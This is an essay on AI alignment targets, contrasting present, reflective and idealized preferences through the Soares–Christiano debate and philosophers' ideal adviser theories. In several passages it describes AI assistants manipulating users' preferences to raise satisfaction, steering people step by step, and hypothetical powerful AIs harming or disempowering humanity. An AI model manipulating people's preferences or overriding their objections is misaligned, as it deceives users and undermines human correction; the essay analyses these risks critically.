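# What kindness on humans' own terms means: present, reflective or idealized preferences

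## Three readings of "on their own terms"

Helping a person on their own terms means helping them by their own standard, such as what they want, value or would choose, regardless of what the helper thinks is good for them. Since the early 2000s, some people who work on artificial intelligence have asked what a very powerful AI would do if it cared about humans at least a little and tried to help them on their own terms. The AI safety researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano have publicly disagreed about the answer. It depends on which of a person's preferences the AI consults, because those preferences often conflict.

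Some of the conflict is between what people want at different times. People often plan to wait for a later reward while both rewards are far off, then switch to the immediate one as the choice gets close. Mood and bodily states such as hunger and arousal also change how impatient people are and how they judge risk. And people want things at several levels of thought at once. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The paper reviews existing research and adds no experiment, so the layers are best treated as a convenient way to sort preferences. The findings about time and mood come from decades of work in psychology and economics.

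### Whose standard

*Deferential care* means helping someone by their own standard, while *benefactor-defined care* means helping them by the helper's. A host gives deferential care by cooking what the guest likes, and benefactor-defined care by cooking what the host considers wholesome. The second meal may well do the guest more good.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists six things an AI might align with: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if they were rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. Instructions, intentions and revealed preferences all come from the person. Gabriel defines interests as what is best for someone "objectively speaking", so serving them means helping on the benefactor's terms whenever the benefactor decides what is objectively good.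 Gabriel still makes a reasonable case for serving interests, arguing that people disagree less about the core of well-being (health, security, shelter, relationships) than about which aims are rational, and that an AI serving interests would not assist in self-harm.

It is harder to say whether informed preferences are the person's own. They start from what this person wants, not from a general theory of the good life. But to arrive at them, as Gabriel points out, a helper has to apply a "corrective lens or filter" to the preferences it observes, and someone has to decide what to correct.

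### The three readings

*Present wants* are what a person wants or would choose now, with the beliefs they have. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside. The diamond is actually in box B, so a helper who gives him box A satisfies his present want but leaves him without a diamond.

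Helpers usually learn present wants from requests and behaviour, but both can mislead. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes such preferences as possibly "underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive", where an adaptive preference is one shaped by a lack of better options. A person can also click on a link without gaining anything from it. More fundamentally, even this reading depends partly on the helper's judgment. Any stretch of behaviour fits many different goals, so a helper may have to make a contestable assumption about how rational the person is before it can infer wants from choices (Gabriel makes this point against relying on revealed preferences).

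*Reflective preferences* are what a person prefers after actually thinking the matter over, with information and time. Fred looks inside both boxes, or listens to someone who has, and then chooses. Because a real person does the reflecting, a helper can ask what that person concluded and can turn out to be wrong about it. However, the helper has to wait for the person to reflect, and many people never think through most of what they want.

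*Idealized preferences* are what a hypothetical improved version of the person, better informed and free of errors, would prefer, or would want for the actual person. These can differ. If a hiker were cured of her fear of heights, she would take the ridge path herself, but she might still want her frightened self to take the valley path. In both cases, no one actually does the reflecting, so the helper has to work out what the improved person would want. This requires an *idealization procedure*, which is a set of choices about which information to add, in what order, which errors to correct and where to stop. For Fred, the procedure adds only one fact.

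The most idealized reading is *extrapolated volition*, Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, specifies that they would know everything the AI knew, think as fast as it does, know themselves perfectly and have more self-control. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolated volition as a goal for a superintelligent AI acting on behalf of all humanity, but the idea also applies to one person.

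### The smoker

A smoker has run out of cigarettes and asks her AI assistant to order a pack. She wants to smoke, but she also wishes she didn't want to, which is a second-order desire (a desire about her own desires). Given a quiet week to think and the facts about smoking and treatment, she would probably decide to quit. If she could go on thinking for many years, with a much better mind than anyone now has, she might devote herself to a cause she has never heard of and care little about cigarettes or even her own health.

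Her conflict is common. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues (2024), in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, estimated from a national survey that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022 and that 67.7% of them wanted to stop completely. About half (53.3%) had tried in the past year, and 8.8% had recently succeeded. Nearly a third did not say they wanted to stop, so a helper who assumes that every smoker secretly wants to quit will often be wrong.

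A helper that serves her *present wants* orders the pack, perhaps after mentioning the risks once. This follows if the helper counts only her request, but she also currently wants to be rid of the craving. If it counts everything she currently wants, it has to weigh the craving against that wish, and the definition of present wants provides no way to do so.

Under the *reflective* reading, the helper invites her to think first. It can tell her facts she may not know, such as that counselling and medication both raise the odds of quitting, and that only 38.3% of people who try to quit use either, as VanFrank and colleagues report. If she decides to quit, it helps her, and it may refuse next week's order if she has asked it to. If she decides that she enjoys smoking and accepts the danger, it orders the pack. The helper still chooses which facts to give her and when to ask, and she could easily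 answer differently at eleven at night in the middle of a craving than on Sunday morning.

A helper that serves *idealized* preferences need not ask the smoker anything. It models what she would want if she had full information and made no errors, and acts on that. The result depends heavily on what the helper counts as an error. If it corrects only false beliefs, and she already knows the risks, the modelled smoker may want the cigarette just as much, in which case the helper fills the order. If it instead treats nicotine craving as a defect and removes it, the modelled smoker has little reason to smoke, and the helper declines the order. Drawing on David Hume, Gabriel makes the general point that full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any aim, including harming oneself. So for idealization to reliably rule out smoking, the procedure must include something besides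 facts and logic.

Under *extrapolated volition*, the cigarette may hardly matter. The helper works on the unfamiliar cause, or steers her life towards it, and decides whether to order the pack for reasons the woman on the sofa could not follow. She would have no practical way to check whether it had extrapolated her wishes correctly.

A helper that practises benefactor-defined care refuses the order because smoking damages health. Outwardly, it behaves just like the idealizing helper that removed the craving from its model, and the difference shows only in what would change each helper's mind. Suppose both learn that this woman, fully informed and free of craving, would still choose to smoke. An idealizing helper that defers to her would then order the cigarettes, while the benefactor-defined helper would still refuse. If an idealizing helper instead keeps adding corrections until its modelled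 smoker quits, it was practising benefactor-defined care from the start.

### Why the helper's abilities matter

Human helpers rarely look far beyond what someone wants now. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life, people should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because they predict one another too badly and are too fond of meddling for others' "own good". If the friend, Fred, has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to very powerful AI. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it anyway would not be helping him.

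The choice of reading therefore matters for AI partly because an AI could act on readings that used to matter mainly to philosophers. No friend can work out what the smoker would want after decades of further thought. An AI much more capable than people might predict this fairly well, or might predict it badly and act on the prediction with great effect.

The other reason is that an AI can change the preferences it consults. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request she makes for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. So far, this is the same problem as the smoker's. But they then imagine that the assistant was trained to increase Alice's future satisfaction, and learned that soothing her worries about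 health worked better than nagging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and truly content, though her earlier self might have been horrified.

An assistant could do the same to the smoker by making her comfortable with smoking. Her present wants would then no longer conflict, and the assistant could easily satisfy them. Reflection offers only partial protection, since the assistant can choose which facts she sees and when. Idealization starts from the actual person, so an assistant that changes her also changes the starting point. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining success for an AI when preferences can change, and found that each either risked undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI would do nothing in many settings. They remain "cautiously optimistic" for the sensible reason that people manage to help each other acceptably without a settled theory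 of how to do it.

A helper also can't stay neutral by only asking questions. People favour a medical treatment more when a doctor describes it by its survival rate than by its death rate, even though the odds are the same. Kanwal and Tran take this and similar findings to mean that asking people what they prefer partly creates their preferences.

AI companies already have to take a position on this, and their positions differ. Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, mixes the readings. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), its statement of how it wants Claude to behave, says Claude should attend to a user's "immediate desires" and "final goals", their right to make decisions within their own life, and their long-term wellbeing. Acceptable reliance on Claude is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection", which is a claim about a hypothetical person unless Claude asks. The document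 also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants and against Claude "imposing its own notion of what is good". It largely leaves Claude to judge how to balance these considerations. OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says OpenAI's models should follow a chain of command made up of its published rules and applicable instructions from the company, developers and users. If the models obeyed or refused according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI's approach is closer to deferential care, although the user is only one of the parties to whom the model defers.

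### The suspicion, and what could test it

The smoker's case suggests that the further a reading moves from present wants, the more the outcome depends on the helper's judgment and the less on the person's. Yudkowsky roughly measures this distance from the person's actual decision. Short-distance wishes are ones the person would readily accept once someone explained them, as Fred would accept box B. Medium-distance wishes would seem obvious only after long education and argument. Long-distance wishes are incomprehensible to the present person. For many smokers, quitting is a short-distance wish at most, and the unfamiliar cause is a long-distance one. As the distance grows, the person loses the ability to catch a mistake, because the helper can learn very little from an objection by someone who cannot understand the proposal.

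The suspicion could still be wrong. Present wants may already contain so much of the helper's interpretation that moving outward adds little more. Or the person might supply the idealization procedure herself, through her meta-preferences, which are preferences about how her own preferences should be formed, changed or interpreted. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he wanted volition "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". A fair test also has to separate the helper's judgments of fact from its judgments of value, because only the judgments of value replace the person's own. A helper who tells Fred where the diamond is uses its own knowledge but leaves his aims alone. A helper who classes a craving as a defect has judged which of the smoker's desires are really hers.

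Several kinds of evidence bear on this. Thought experiments and philosophical arguments can show what a reading would require of a helper and whether its definition is coherent, but they rely on intuitions that not everyone shares. Mathematical results can establish what even the most capable helper could not infer from behaviour alone, provided their assumptions fit real people. Experiments can test whether actual reflection settles preferences, though over minutes or weeks and rarely over years. Surveys and field experiments measure how much help against their own impulses people will accept. Clinical studies can show whether patients later endorse a treatment they refused, but that endorsement does not by itself make the treatment right. Trials and usage records of AI assistants cover current systems, and much stronger ones may behave differently. Work on assistants that aim to widen a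 person's options bears on whether a helper needs a model of ideal preferences at all. Researchers cannot use any of these methods to observe an idealized preference directly, because the idealized person does not exist, so they can only observe what real people do when they come partway to that ideal.

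## Thought experiments about a slightly kind AI

Soares's 2023 LessWrong essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* argues, partly through parables, that an AI would not come to care about other beings' flourishing unless someone worked to make it care. In the comments, Christiano accepted that narrow claim but disputed the impression the essay gave him that an AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them for their atoms. The two then argued at length about what caring a little would involve, and others joined in. The 2024 LessWrong thread *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being 'slightly nice'?* reprints much of the exchange and adds new answers.

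### Christiano's definition

Christiano used "kindness" to mean "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents", where a weak agent is one without the power to make the helper cooperate. He measured it roughly by the share of its resources a mind would spend on helping such agents get what they want. He had in mind a millionth or less, enough for a trivial effort but not a real sacrifice. A very powerful AI would have so many resources that even this share could help them a lot. Soares agreed that a trillionth, spent "in precisely the right way", would give living humans a decent chance of an enjoyable future, so he and Christiano mostly argued about what the right way is.

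Christiano used cows as an example. Someone who only likes the look of cows could get more of what they like by replacing them with improved cow-shaped objects. A kind person wants the actual cows to get what they want, and avoids doing anything to them that they would find "crazy and perverse if they understood it". That last condition already goes a little beyond present wants, because cows don't understand human plans and the helper has to imagine a cow that does.

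Christiano thought it indefensible to put the chance of kind AI near zero, since the only intelligent species anyone has observed is slightly kind. Soares was far more pessimistic.

### Granting wishes

Soares renamed the idea "pseudokindness" because he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations, and he complained that Christiano had left the idea underdefined. There are many ways to satisfy a person's preferences, and most of them do the person little good. Soares accepted that a capable AI could work out which way humans would call correct, but he doubted that it would be motivated to act on that one.

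In his first case, an AI sets aside a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes, and only the most careful and conscientious people make wishes that leave them alive and well. He later compared this to letting teenagers commit permanently to whatever philosophy they hold at the time. The AI uses enormous power to satisfy people's present wants.

Plain wish-granting has a decent argument behind it. It requires less judgment from the helper about what is good than any other policy, so a helper with odd values has less room to impose them. The person can also check whether she got what she asked for. And in ordinary life, people mostly survive getting what they want. But that is partly because their wishes are small and come true slowly, and because other people can step in. A powerful AI could remove all of these protections at once.

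Yudkowsky and Soares have since made the case against wish-granting in more detail. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that grants any wish within a small budget of energy and matter, until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. The problem here seems to be granting one person's wish regardless of what others want, more than serving present wants as such, since nearly everyone else wants to go on living and an AI that counted their wants too would refuse. In their next version, the AI separates people so that they can't kill each other and gives each of them limited wishes, and all but the most cautious ruin their own minds or lives. This is harder to answer, because other people's wants no longer give the AI a reason to refuse.

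A helper could add safeguards, such as a warning, a waiting period or a way to undo the wish. Someone then has to decide which wishes are dangerous enough to need them. If the helper decides, it is again relying on its own judgment. The person could choose the safeguards herself, but she would have to foresee which of her future wishes to distrust.

### The baby and the aliens

Soares also asked what a pseudokind AI would do with a baby: "Does it have the baby age?" A baby wants milk, warmth and company, and has no opinion about growing up. An AI could satisfy those wants perfectly while keeping it a baby for ever. Nearly everyone would call that monstrous, but the baby's own wants give no basis for that judgment.

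In *Computational Principles of Caregiving*, the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner defines caring actions as those that maximize how well things go for the person cared for later, when that person has to act alone. The carer does this by shaping the surroundings, reducing risk and allowing safe exploration. On this definition, the baby clearly has to grow up. But the definition doesn't settle what kind of adult the baby should become, since different upbringings produce different adults, many of whom would be glad of the upbringing they had.

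The example of the baby therefore shows that deferring to someone's preferences doesn't always settle how to care for them. It is less relevant to Christiano's claim, because he was considering creatures that communicate clearly and have preferences about as coherent as human ones. But it also applies to adults when an AI raises possibilities they have never formed a view about, such as radical changes to their own minds.

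The third case concerns human kindness. Suppose humans met a young alien species and could fulfil its desires, leave it alone to mature, or teach it the meaning of friendship. Soares guessed that humans would teach it friendship. Similarly, he might pay five dollars to have every fish's preferences satisfied, but not if the same five dollars could satisfy them in a way that also taught the fish about friendship. His point was that even when a preference is cheap to satisfy, the helper will spend the money on a similar option instead if it likes that option better.

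If Soares is right about this, human kindness is partly care on the benefactor's terms, and Christiano's one example of a kind species doesn't support his argument. One commenter on the essay offered himself as evidence. He loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that even people who love nature might remove child-killing mosquitoes and agonizing parasites from it if they could. They expect that an AI that wanted to preserve humans would also want to make changes.

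These are guesses about what people would do with powers they have never had, and the chicken comment is one man's report of his feelings. Still, they make it hard to treat "humans are slightly kind" as settled evidence of deferential care in particular.

### Asking first

Christiano thought Soares was making a simple thing sound difficult. He argued that if the creatures dislike the help, an ordinary person tries a different way of helping. Some utilitarians might go ahead with a plan that the recipients considered as bad as murder, but he thought most people "would consult the beneficiaries", learn that they objected, and drop the plan. He added that in practice, respecting someone's preferences usually involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination, and that a helper doesn't need extrapolated volition to avoid killing everyone.

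Respecting people's objections is different from granting their wishes. An objection only rules out something the helper might do, so a helper that lets people veto its plans can still decline to carry out theirs.

The veto rules out quite a lot. The table applies it to five of the futures Yudkowsky and Soares describe in which an AI cares about humans slightly and badly. They offer these futures as illustrations, not predictions.

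| What the AI does | Would asking people first prevent it? |
| --- | --- |
| Grants any wish, including one for humanity's destruction | Yes, if it asks everyone the wish would affect |
| Separates people and gives each of them limited wishes | Partly: many would refuse the separation, but they would still want the wishes |
| Governs humanity by the values of the 2020s for ever | Only if it keeps asking as people change |
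| Copies everyone's brain into a simulation and leaves them there | Probably, since many people would regard this as death |
| Steers how people grow and change to suit its own preferences | Not reliably, since the people it has changed may approve |

Soares could reply that the veto only helps if the AI cares in a way that includes asking. That is true, but any AI that aims at what people want has a reason to ask, because it should treat "we hate this" as strong evidence that it is failing. An AI with a different aim, such as keeping humans healthy or preserving their current appearance, has much less reason to listen.

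A slightly kind AI may have other aims as well. One commenter asked why an AI with a faint preference for respecting the weak couldn't also have a faint preference for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano answered that he was disputing only the claim that an AI would be indifferent to humans. He found it "totally plausible" that an AI would care about humans in ways that conflict with what humans want. This concedes a lot about whether a slightly kind AI would be good for people, but it doesn't weaken his narrower argument against indifference.

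An answer in the 2024 thread raises another doubt about asking. Its writer argues that people learned to care for one another well over many generations, because those who were cared for badly complained and had enough power to make their carers change. An AI much stronger than humans would not face this pressure, so it could ask, hear the objection and carry on. Christiano's definition covers this case in principle, since it is specifically about kindness to the powerless, but human history is less reassuring about that kind of kindness than about kindness between equals.

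### Endorsing every step

Soares's best reply was that people might never object. He imagined creatures whose preferences aren't very consistent. They "endorse each step of the chain" but end up somewhere they wouldn't have endorsed if someone had extrapolated their volition at the start.

For instance, an AI might offer a man a small change that makes him slightly less prone to boredom. He accepts, likes the result, and accepts another the next year. Thirty years later he watches the same film every day and tells the AI that he has never been happier. The man never disliked the help, so Christiano's rule never required the AI to try something else. Alice's assistant had much the same effect more quickly when it soothed her out of worrying about her diet.

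Consulting him failed because he was a slightly different person each time he approved. In year ten he approved of year eleven, but nobody asked him in year one about year thirty. The obvious fix is to describe the whole path to him in year one, including the film, and ask whether he approves. If he is appalled, his present wants are enough to stop the process, without any extrapolation. Christiano can therefore keep his rule and apply it to destinations as well as steps, but the AI has to know where the steps lead and describe it honestly.

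In a harder version, the man hears the description and shrugs, or can't really follow it, and only an extrapolated version of him would object. No question put to the actual man would reveal a problem, so finding one requires appealing to his extrapolated volition. But it is also least clear in this version that anything has gone wrong.

Growing up is similar. A ten-year-old might be dismayed by an accurate description of her life at forty, but most people don't conclude that growing up wronged her. So an earlier self's disapproval can't always be decisive. One difference is that the AI chose which changes to offer the man, and he saw only those. Asking him about each offer couldn't tell him what the AI had left out.

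Extrapolation doesn't obviously solve this, because a helper that can steer a person can also steer its model of that person. Soares suspected that humans who extrapolated an alien species' volition would feel "tempted to bend the process" until the aliens learned the meaning of friendship.

Leaving people alone would prevent the steering. One commenter asked whether a cautious helper need do anything worse to the aliens than that, and added that a helper could also care about the aliens' own way of reflecting. Vladimir Nesov suggested strict non-intervention as a first approximation to pseudokindness. He thought that talking about preferences encourages a helper to intervene, when the task is to offer acceptable options without manipulation. But Nesov also pointed out that isolated people can still destroy themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with the simulation in the table,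 where the first people to master their new environment become permanent dictators. An AI that left everyone alone would also be withholding cures that nearly all of them want.

### Whether the kindness would last

The discussion so far had asked what the recipients would want after reflection. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked what would happen to the helper's own values as it reflected and grew more powerful. He thought an AI of roughly human ability might conceivably share the human idea of kindness, but expected its idea to diverge from ours beyond that level. A more reflective AI might see no reason to favour beings who happen to exist over beings who could exist. Or it might direct its kindness at some ideal of a human that no living human resembles. Habryka thought that he himself would probably end up giving no special consideration to those who happened to be alive in 2022.

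Christiano replied that this was really a claim about what humans would value after thinking for a long time, and he doubted that they would give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, also found the claim implausible. He could imagine wanting, on reflection, to switch off spare copies of himself to free up resources, partly because his current self would accept that decision. But he would probably still keep alive anyone who preferred to live. Greenblatt's condition is useful because it lets reflection overrule a present want only where the present person would accept that.

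Another commenter argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its own reflection away from results it would find horrifying. Habryka answered that the process needn't feel horrifying to the AI. This is the same chain of endorsed steps as before, except that here the AI is the one that changes.

Habryka compared concern for existing agents' preferences to an ancient concern for the gods. Someone from a pre-modern era might find it strange that future people do nothing for the gods, but those future people would have stopped because they no longer think the concept describes anything real, not because they became harsh. I think the comparison is weak for people who object to being killed, because they exist and object whatever theory of preferences the AI adopts. It works better for his other example, a rat. Habryka said he didn't really know what it means for a rat to want something, and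 an AI might find it similarly unclear what it means for a human to want something.

The 2024 answer that doubted the value of asking also listed what "a human's values" could refer to:

- the desires and urges active in the person's mind at the moment
- the goals the person would state if asked on the spot
- the goals the person would write down after an hour's thought and a talk with friends
- some combination of everything the person has learned to value, including unconsciously
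- the result of a long process of self-reflection, which depends on how someone sets the process up
- something else

The first two are present wants, and the third is a modest reflective preference. The fifth comes close to extrapolated volition if the process runs far enough. The fourth fits none of the usual readings, because the helper would have to infer it from the person's mind, and the person might not recognize the answer. To show what a bad choice could do, the writer imagined an AI that extracts everyone's momentary mental states and fills the universe with copies, frozen in bliss. An AI using only the first might do this, but one using the second or third almost certainly wouldn't, because hardly anyone would ask for it.

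### Avoiding disaster and getting it right

Soares and Christiano disagree largely because they set different tests. Christiano asked whether a helper would bring about something its recipients consider as bad as death. Soares asked whether things would go well for them overall, by their own lights "as extrapolated at the beginning". A helper that honoured every firm refusal would probably pass Christiano's test, but it could easily fail Soares's by giving people comfortable, limited lives and never mentioning possibilities they would have valued far more.

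In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, discusses a person who wakes up in an alien civilization, strong enough to kill everyone and get away with it. A nice person wouldn't kill them, even though the aliens want different things. This kind of niceness fits the first test and requires no theory of what the aliens would want if they were wiser.

Yudkowsky and Soares have themselves moved towards separating the two tests. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that humanity could one day, in principle, build an AI that aims at what humans are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser. But they consider this much less important in practice than an AI that lets humans correct it when they notice a mistake. This gives real people's objections a role similar to the one Christiano gave them. Yudkowsky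 and Soares think an AI's willingness to be corrected will be hard to maintain as AIs become more capable, whereas Christiano treated it as an ordinary part of trying to help.

None of these cases can show that extrapolated volition is the right standard. Soares judges the chain of endorsed steps by extrapolating from its starting point, which takes that standard for granted. If the standard is the man's final opinion, his thirty years went very well. Most people who hear about him will still feel that something went wrong, though they know nothing about his extrapolated volition. They may be assuming that he would have objected at the start, or they may dislike the AI's steering. Or they may just think that watching one film every day is a poor way to live, in which case they are judging his life by their own standard rather than his.

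## Ideal adviser theories of a person's good

Philosophers were working on idealized preferences for more than a century before Yudkowsky proposed extrapolated volition. They mostly wanted to know what makes a life good for the person living it, without a particular helper in mind. But anyone who wants to help people by their own standard needs an account of what that standard is, and people who feel sure that the man with his one film has missed something may be assuming such an account.

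The simplest account bases a person's good on their present wants. As Heathwood (2014) describes it in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, getting what they want is good for people, and wanting something that doesn't happen is bad for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two cases that are problems for this account. In one, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage will be unhappy, so she can get what she wants and gain nothing from it. In the other, someone has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but he would love it and so would benefit from something he doesn't want.

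### From Sidgwick's forecast to Railton's adviser

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher, suggested in *The Methods of Ethics* that a person's good is what he would desire if he had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. The stronger the desire would be, the better the thing is for him. The emotional forecast matters because the woman could accept that her marriage will probably fail without knowing what living in it would feel like.

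Richard Brandt turned this into a test in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). In what he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt called a desire rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. For example, a man might avoid all dogs because one bit him when he was four. If the fear goes once he has pictured often enough how rarely dogs bite, it was irrational. Nobody has to judge whether the fear is sensible, so the test leaves a helper little room to meddle. But any sufficiently stubborn desire passes. A nicotine craving, for instance, has a chemical basis and might well persist however often a smoker pictures the damage to their lungs.

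Peter Railton's version has drawn much of the later criticism. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, which includes his two main papers on the subject from 1986, Railton (2003) objects that people's wants often reflect ignorance, confusion or lack of thought, as they discover in hindsight. He looks instead to the facts behind the wants. Just as sugar tastes sweet to someone because of what sugar is like and what she is like, a thing attracts a person because of facts about the thing, the person and the circumstances. These facts hold whether or not she knows them.

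Zhuang (2025) retells Railton's main example in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*. Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, not knowing that clear liquids would help him and milk would not. A fully informed and rational Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids, so they are good for him whatever he currently thinks. Railton adds that people can learn such things without any theory. If Lonnie happens to drink something clear and feels better, he will be more inclined to choose it next time.

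Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, which is different from what the informed Lonnie would want for himself. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces the steps that lead to this. On successive definitions, something is good for a person if and only if:

1. she wants it
2. she would want it if she had full information about it and its consequences
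3. she would want it if she had full information about every life open to her, could understand that information, had experienced all those lives, and was good at choosing means to her ends
4. her fully informed self, contemplating her actual situation, would want her to want it

Each addition up to the third definition makes the informed self wiser and less like the person. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving theorems. That self would like to spend its evenings on hard problems, but this hardly shows such evenings would be good for the labourer. Similarly, a fully informed self never needs a map, even though the actual person may be lost. Railton's definition handles both cases by making the informed self an adviser who can take the person's ignorance and limits into account. The hiker in the earlier example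 did the same when, cured of her fear, she still wanted her frightened self to take the valley path.

### A good that leaves a person cold

Railton also held that what is good for someone must connect with what he would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive. A theory that ignored this would give "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, gives the example of Ann, whose job is tedious and meaningless to her, whose family manipulates her and whose religion shames her. Work, family and religion are good for many people, but it would be absurd to insist that Ann's are good for her.

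Philosophers often cite the requirement but disagree about what it demands. On a strict reading, a thing is good for someone only if she values that very thing. Fanciullo objects that infants and cats probably don't value anything in this sense, although health is surely good for them. He also imagines a person who constantly enjoys eating, dancing and reading but doesn't value enjoyment. He thinks this person's life must still be better than one spent staring at a wall. He therefore prefers a looser reading, which requires only that the person have some positive feeling in connection with the thing.

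The looser reading is more plausible, but it gives people little protection from a helper. The man who watches the same film every day, for example, feels very positive about it. Railton's wording leaves another loophole. He asks what the person would find attractive "at least if he were rational and aware", so the improved person could be attracted to something that the actual person doesn't care about. Several critics object to this.

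### Comparing every possible life

Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubted that a fully informed self could exist at all. Gwern, in the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. To rank the lives open to a person, the informed self must know what each would be like from the inside.
2. Descriptions can't fully convey this, because some experiences teach things that nobody can learn in another way.
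3. So the informed self has to live the lives, either remembering the earlier ones as it goes or forgetting each before it starts the next.
4. If it remembers, it can't experience the later lives as the person would have lived them.
5. If it forgets, it judges from a different standpoint each time, its judgments may conflict, and the theory provides no way to choose between them.

Sobel's example for the fourth step is a first kiss. A person could have had her first kiss with any of several people. To compare these possible kisses properly, her informed self would have to experience each one as a first, which is impossible once it has experienced any of them.

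Gwern collects several replies. One is to drop the assumption that the informed self must never make a mistake, since no way of judging lives would meet that standard. Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives in pairs, using a points system to settle ties and inconsistencies, and accepting a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. Anton Tupa argued that the informed self can assess a life without taking the viewpoint of the person living it. A commenter suggested that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, neither life is better for that person.

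The first two replies would help someone who has to estimate which life is better, but they don't help a theory that defines the better life as the one the informed self prefers. On such a theory, there is no separate fact about which life is better for the informed self to get wrong. The commenter's reply does better because it keeps the definition and accepts that it sometimes gives no answer. But this reply also makes the theory less useful for choosing between very different lives, which is where someone might want it.

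Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, explains it by contrasting two kinds of choice. Someone can taste both liquorice and peach ice cream without their tastes changing. But choosing between a life of noticing and sharing other people's feelings and a life of stubbornly ignoring them also means choosing which sensibilities to develop, and only a particular sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no character on which to base a preference. Norlin points out that this shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. That is fair, but a theory that defines a person's good by what this adviser wants needs some account of what the adviser is like.

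Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) makes a more practical case. Learning enough to judge would take a person lifetimes, and her judgment could change whenever she learned something new, so there is no obvious place to stop. If the theorist stops at the science of the person's own day, what is good for her depends on when she was born. Gwern replies that these are limits of human minds, which a sufficiently powerful agent need not share. But the adviser was supposed to be a version of this person, and the more powerful the agent is, the harder it is to see why its preferences should count as hers.

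J. David Velleman's objection applies even when there is very little to learn. *Brandt's Definition of Good* (Velleman 1988) starts from the premises that people can take in a fact only in some form, such as words, figures or pictures, and that different forms of the same fact affect their desires differently. If no form is the correct one, there is no single answer to what someone would want once she knew the facts. The smoker could learn her risk of lung disease from a table of percentages, a photograph of a lung or an afternoon with a man who can't climb his own stairs. Brandt's demand for vividness doesn't settle which she should get, because a helper could also make the pleasure of a cigarette after dinner vivid to her. Giving her every form wouldn't settle what she would want either, if the order affects her desires.

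### Whether the adviser has any authority

Suppose that a fully informed adviser could exist. Rosati's other objection is that the actual person might have no reason to care what it wants:

1. Something can be good for a person only if it connects with what she cares about.
2. Fully understanding her options may take emotional capacities that she lacks.
3. An adviser with those capacities may care about things that she doesn't, and she may not care what it wants for her.
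4. So the adviser's wishes don't settle what is good for her.

Norlin illustrates this with someone who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but she has none herself, so the adviser's wish that she be gentler may mean as little to her as an imaginary chocolate-lover's wishes mean to someone who hates chocolate. Norlin reasonably adds that whether real people would care what such an adviser wanted for them is an empirical question.

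Sarch (2010) rejects the first premise. He examines five arguments Rosati gives for requiring some such connection to what a person can care about, and concludes that none works. Rejecting the premise would save the adviser's authority, but it would also give up much of the protection that Railton's requirement seemed to provide.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, keeps more of that protection. Rosati had objected that full-information theories identify a person with her current motives, and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers that personal ideals are among a person's motives. If the tactless friend wishes she were kinder, her adviser can appeal to a motive she already has. If she is content as she is, her adviser has no such motive to appeal to, and Rosati's objection still seems strong.

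The definition also doesn't require the adviser to be kind. Shemmer points out that John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often simply because John would like it clean. If an informed self wanted leisure for itself and hard work for the actual person, most people would conclude that the informed self was perverse, not that hard work was good for her. Sobel (1994) even raises the possibility that the informed self would despise the actual one and wish it dead. Gwern dismisses this as anthropomorphism, but that seems too quick, because the adviser is by definition an improved version of a human.

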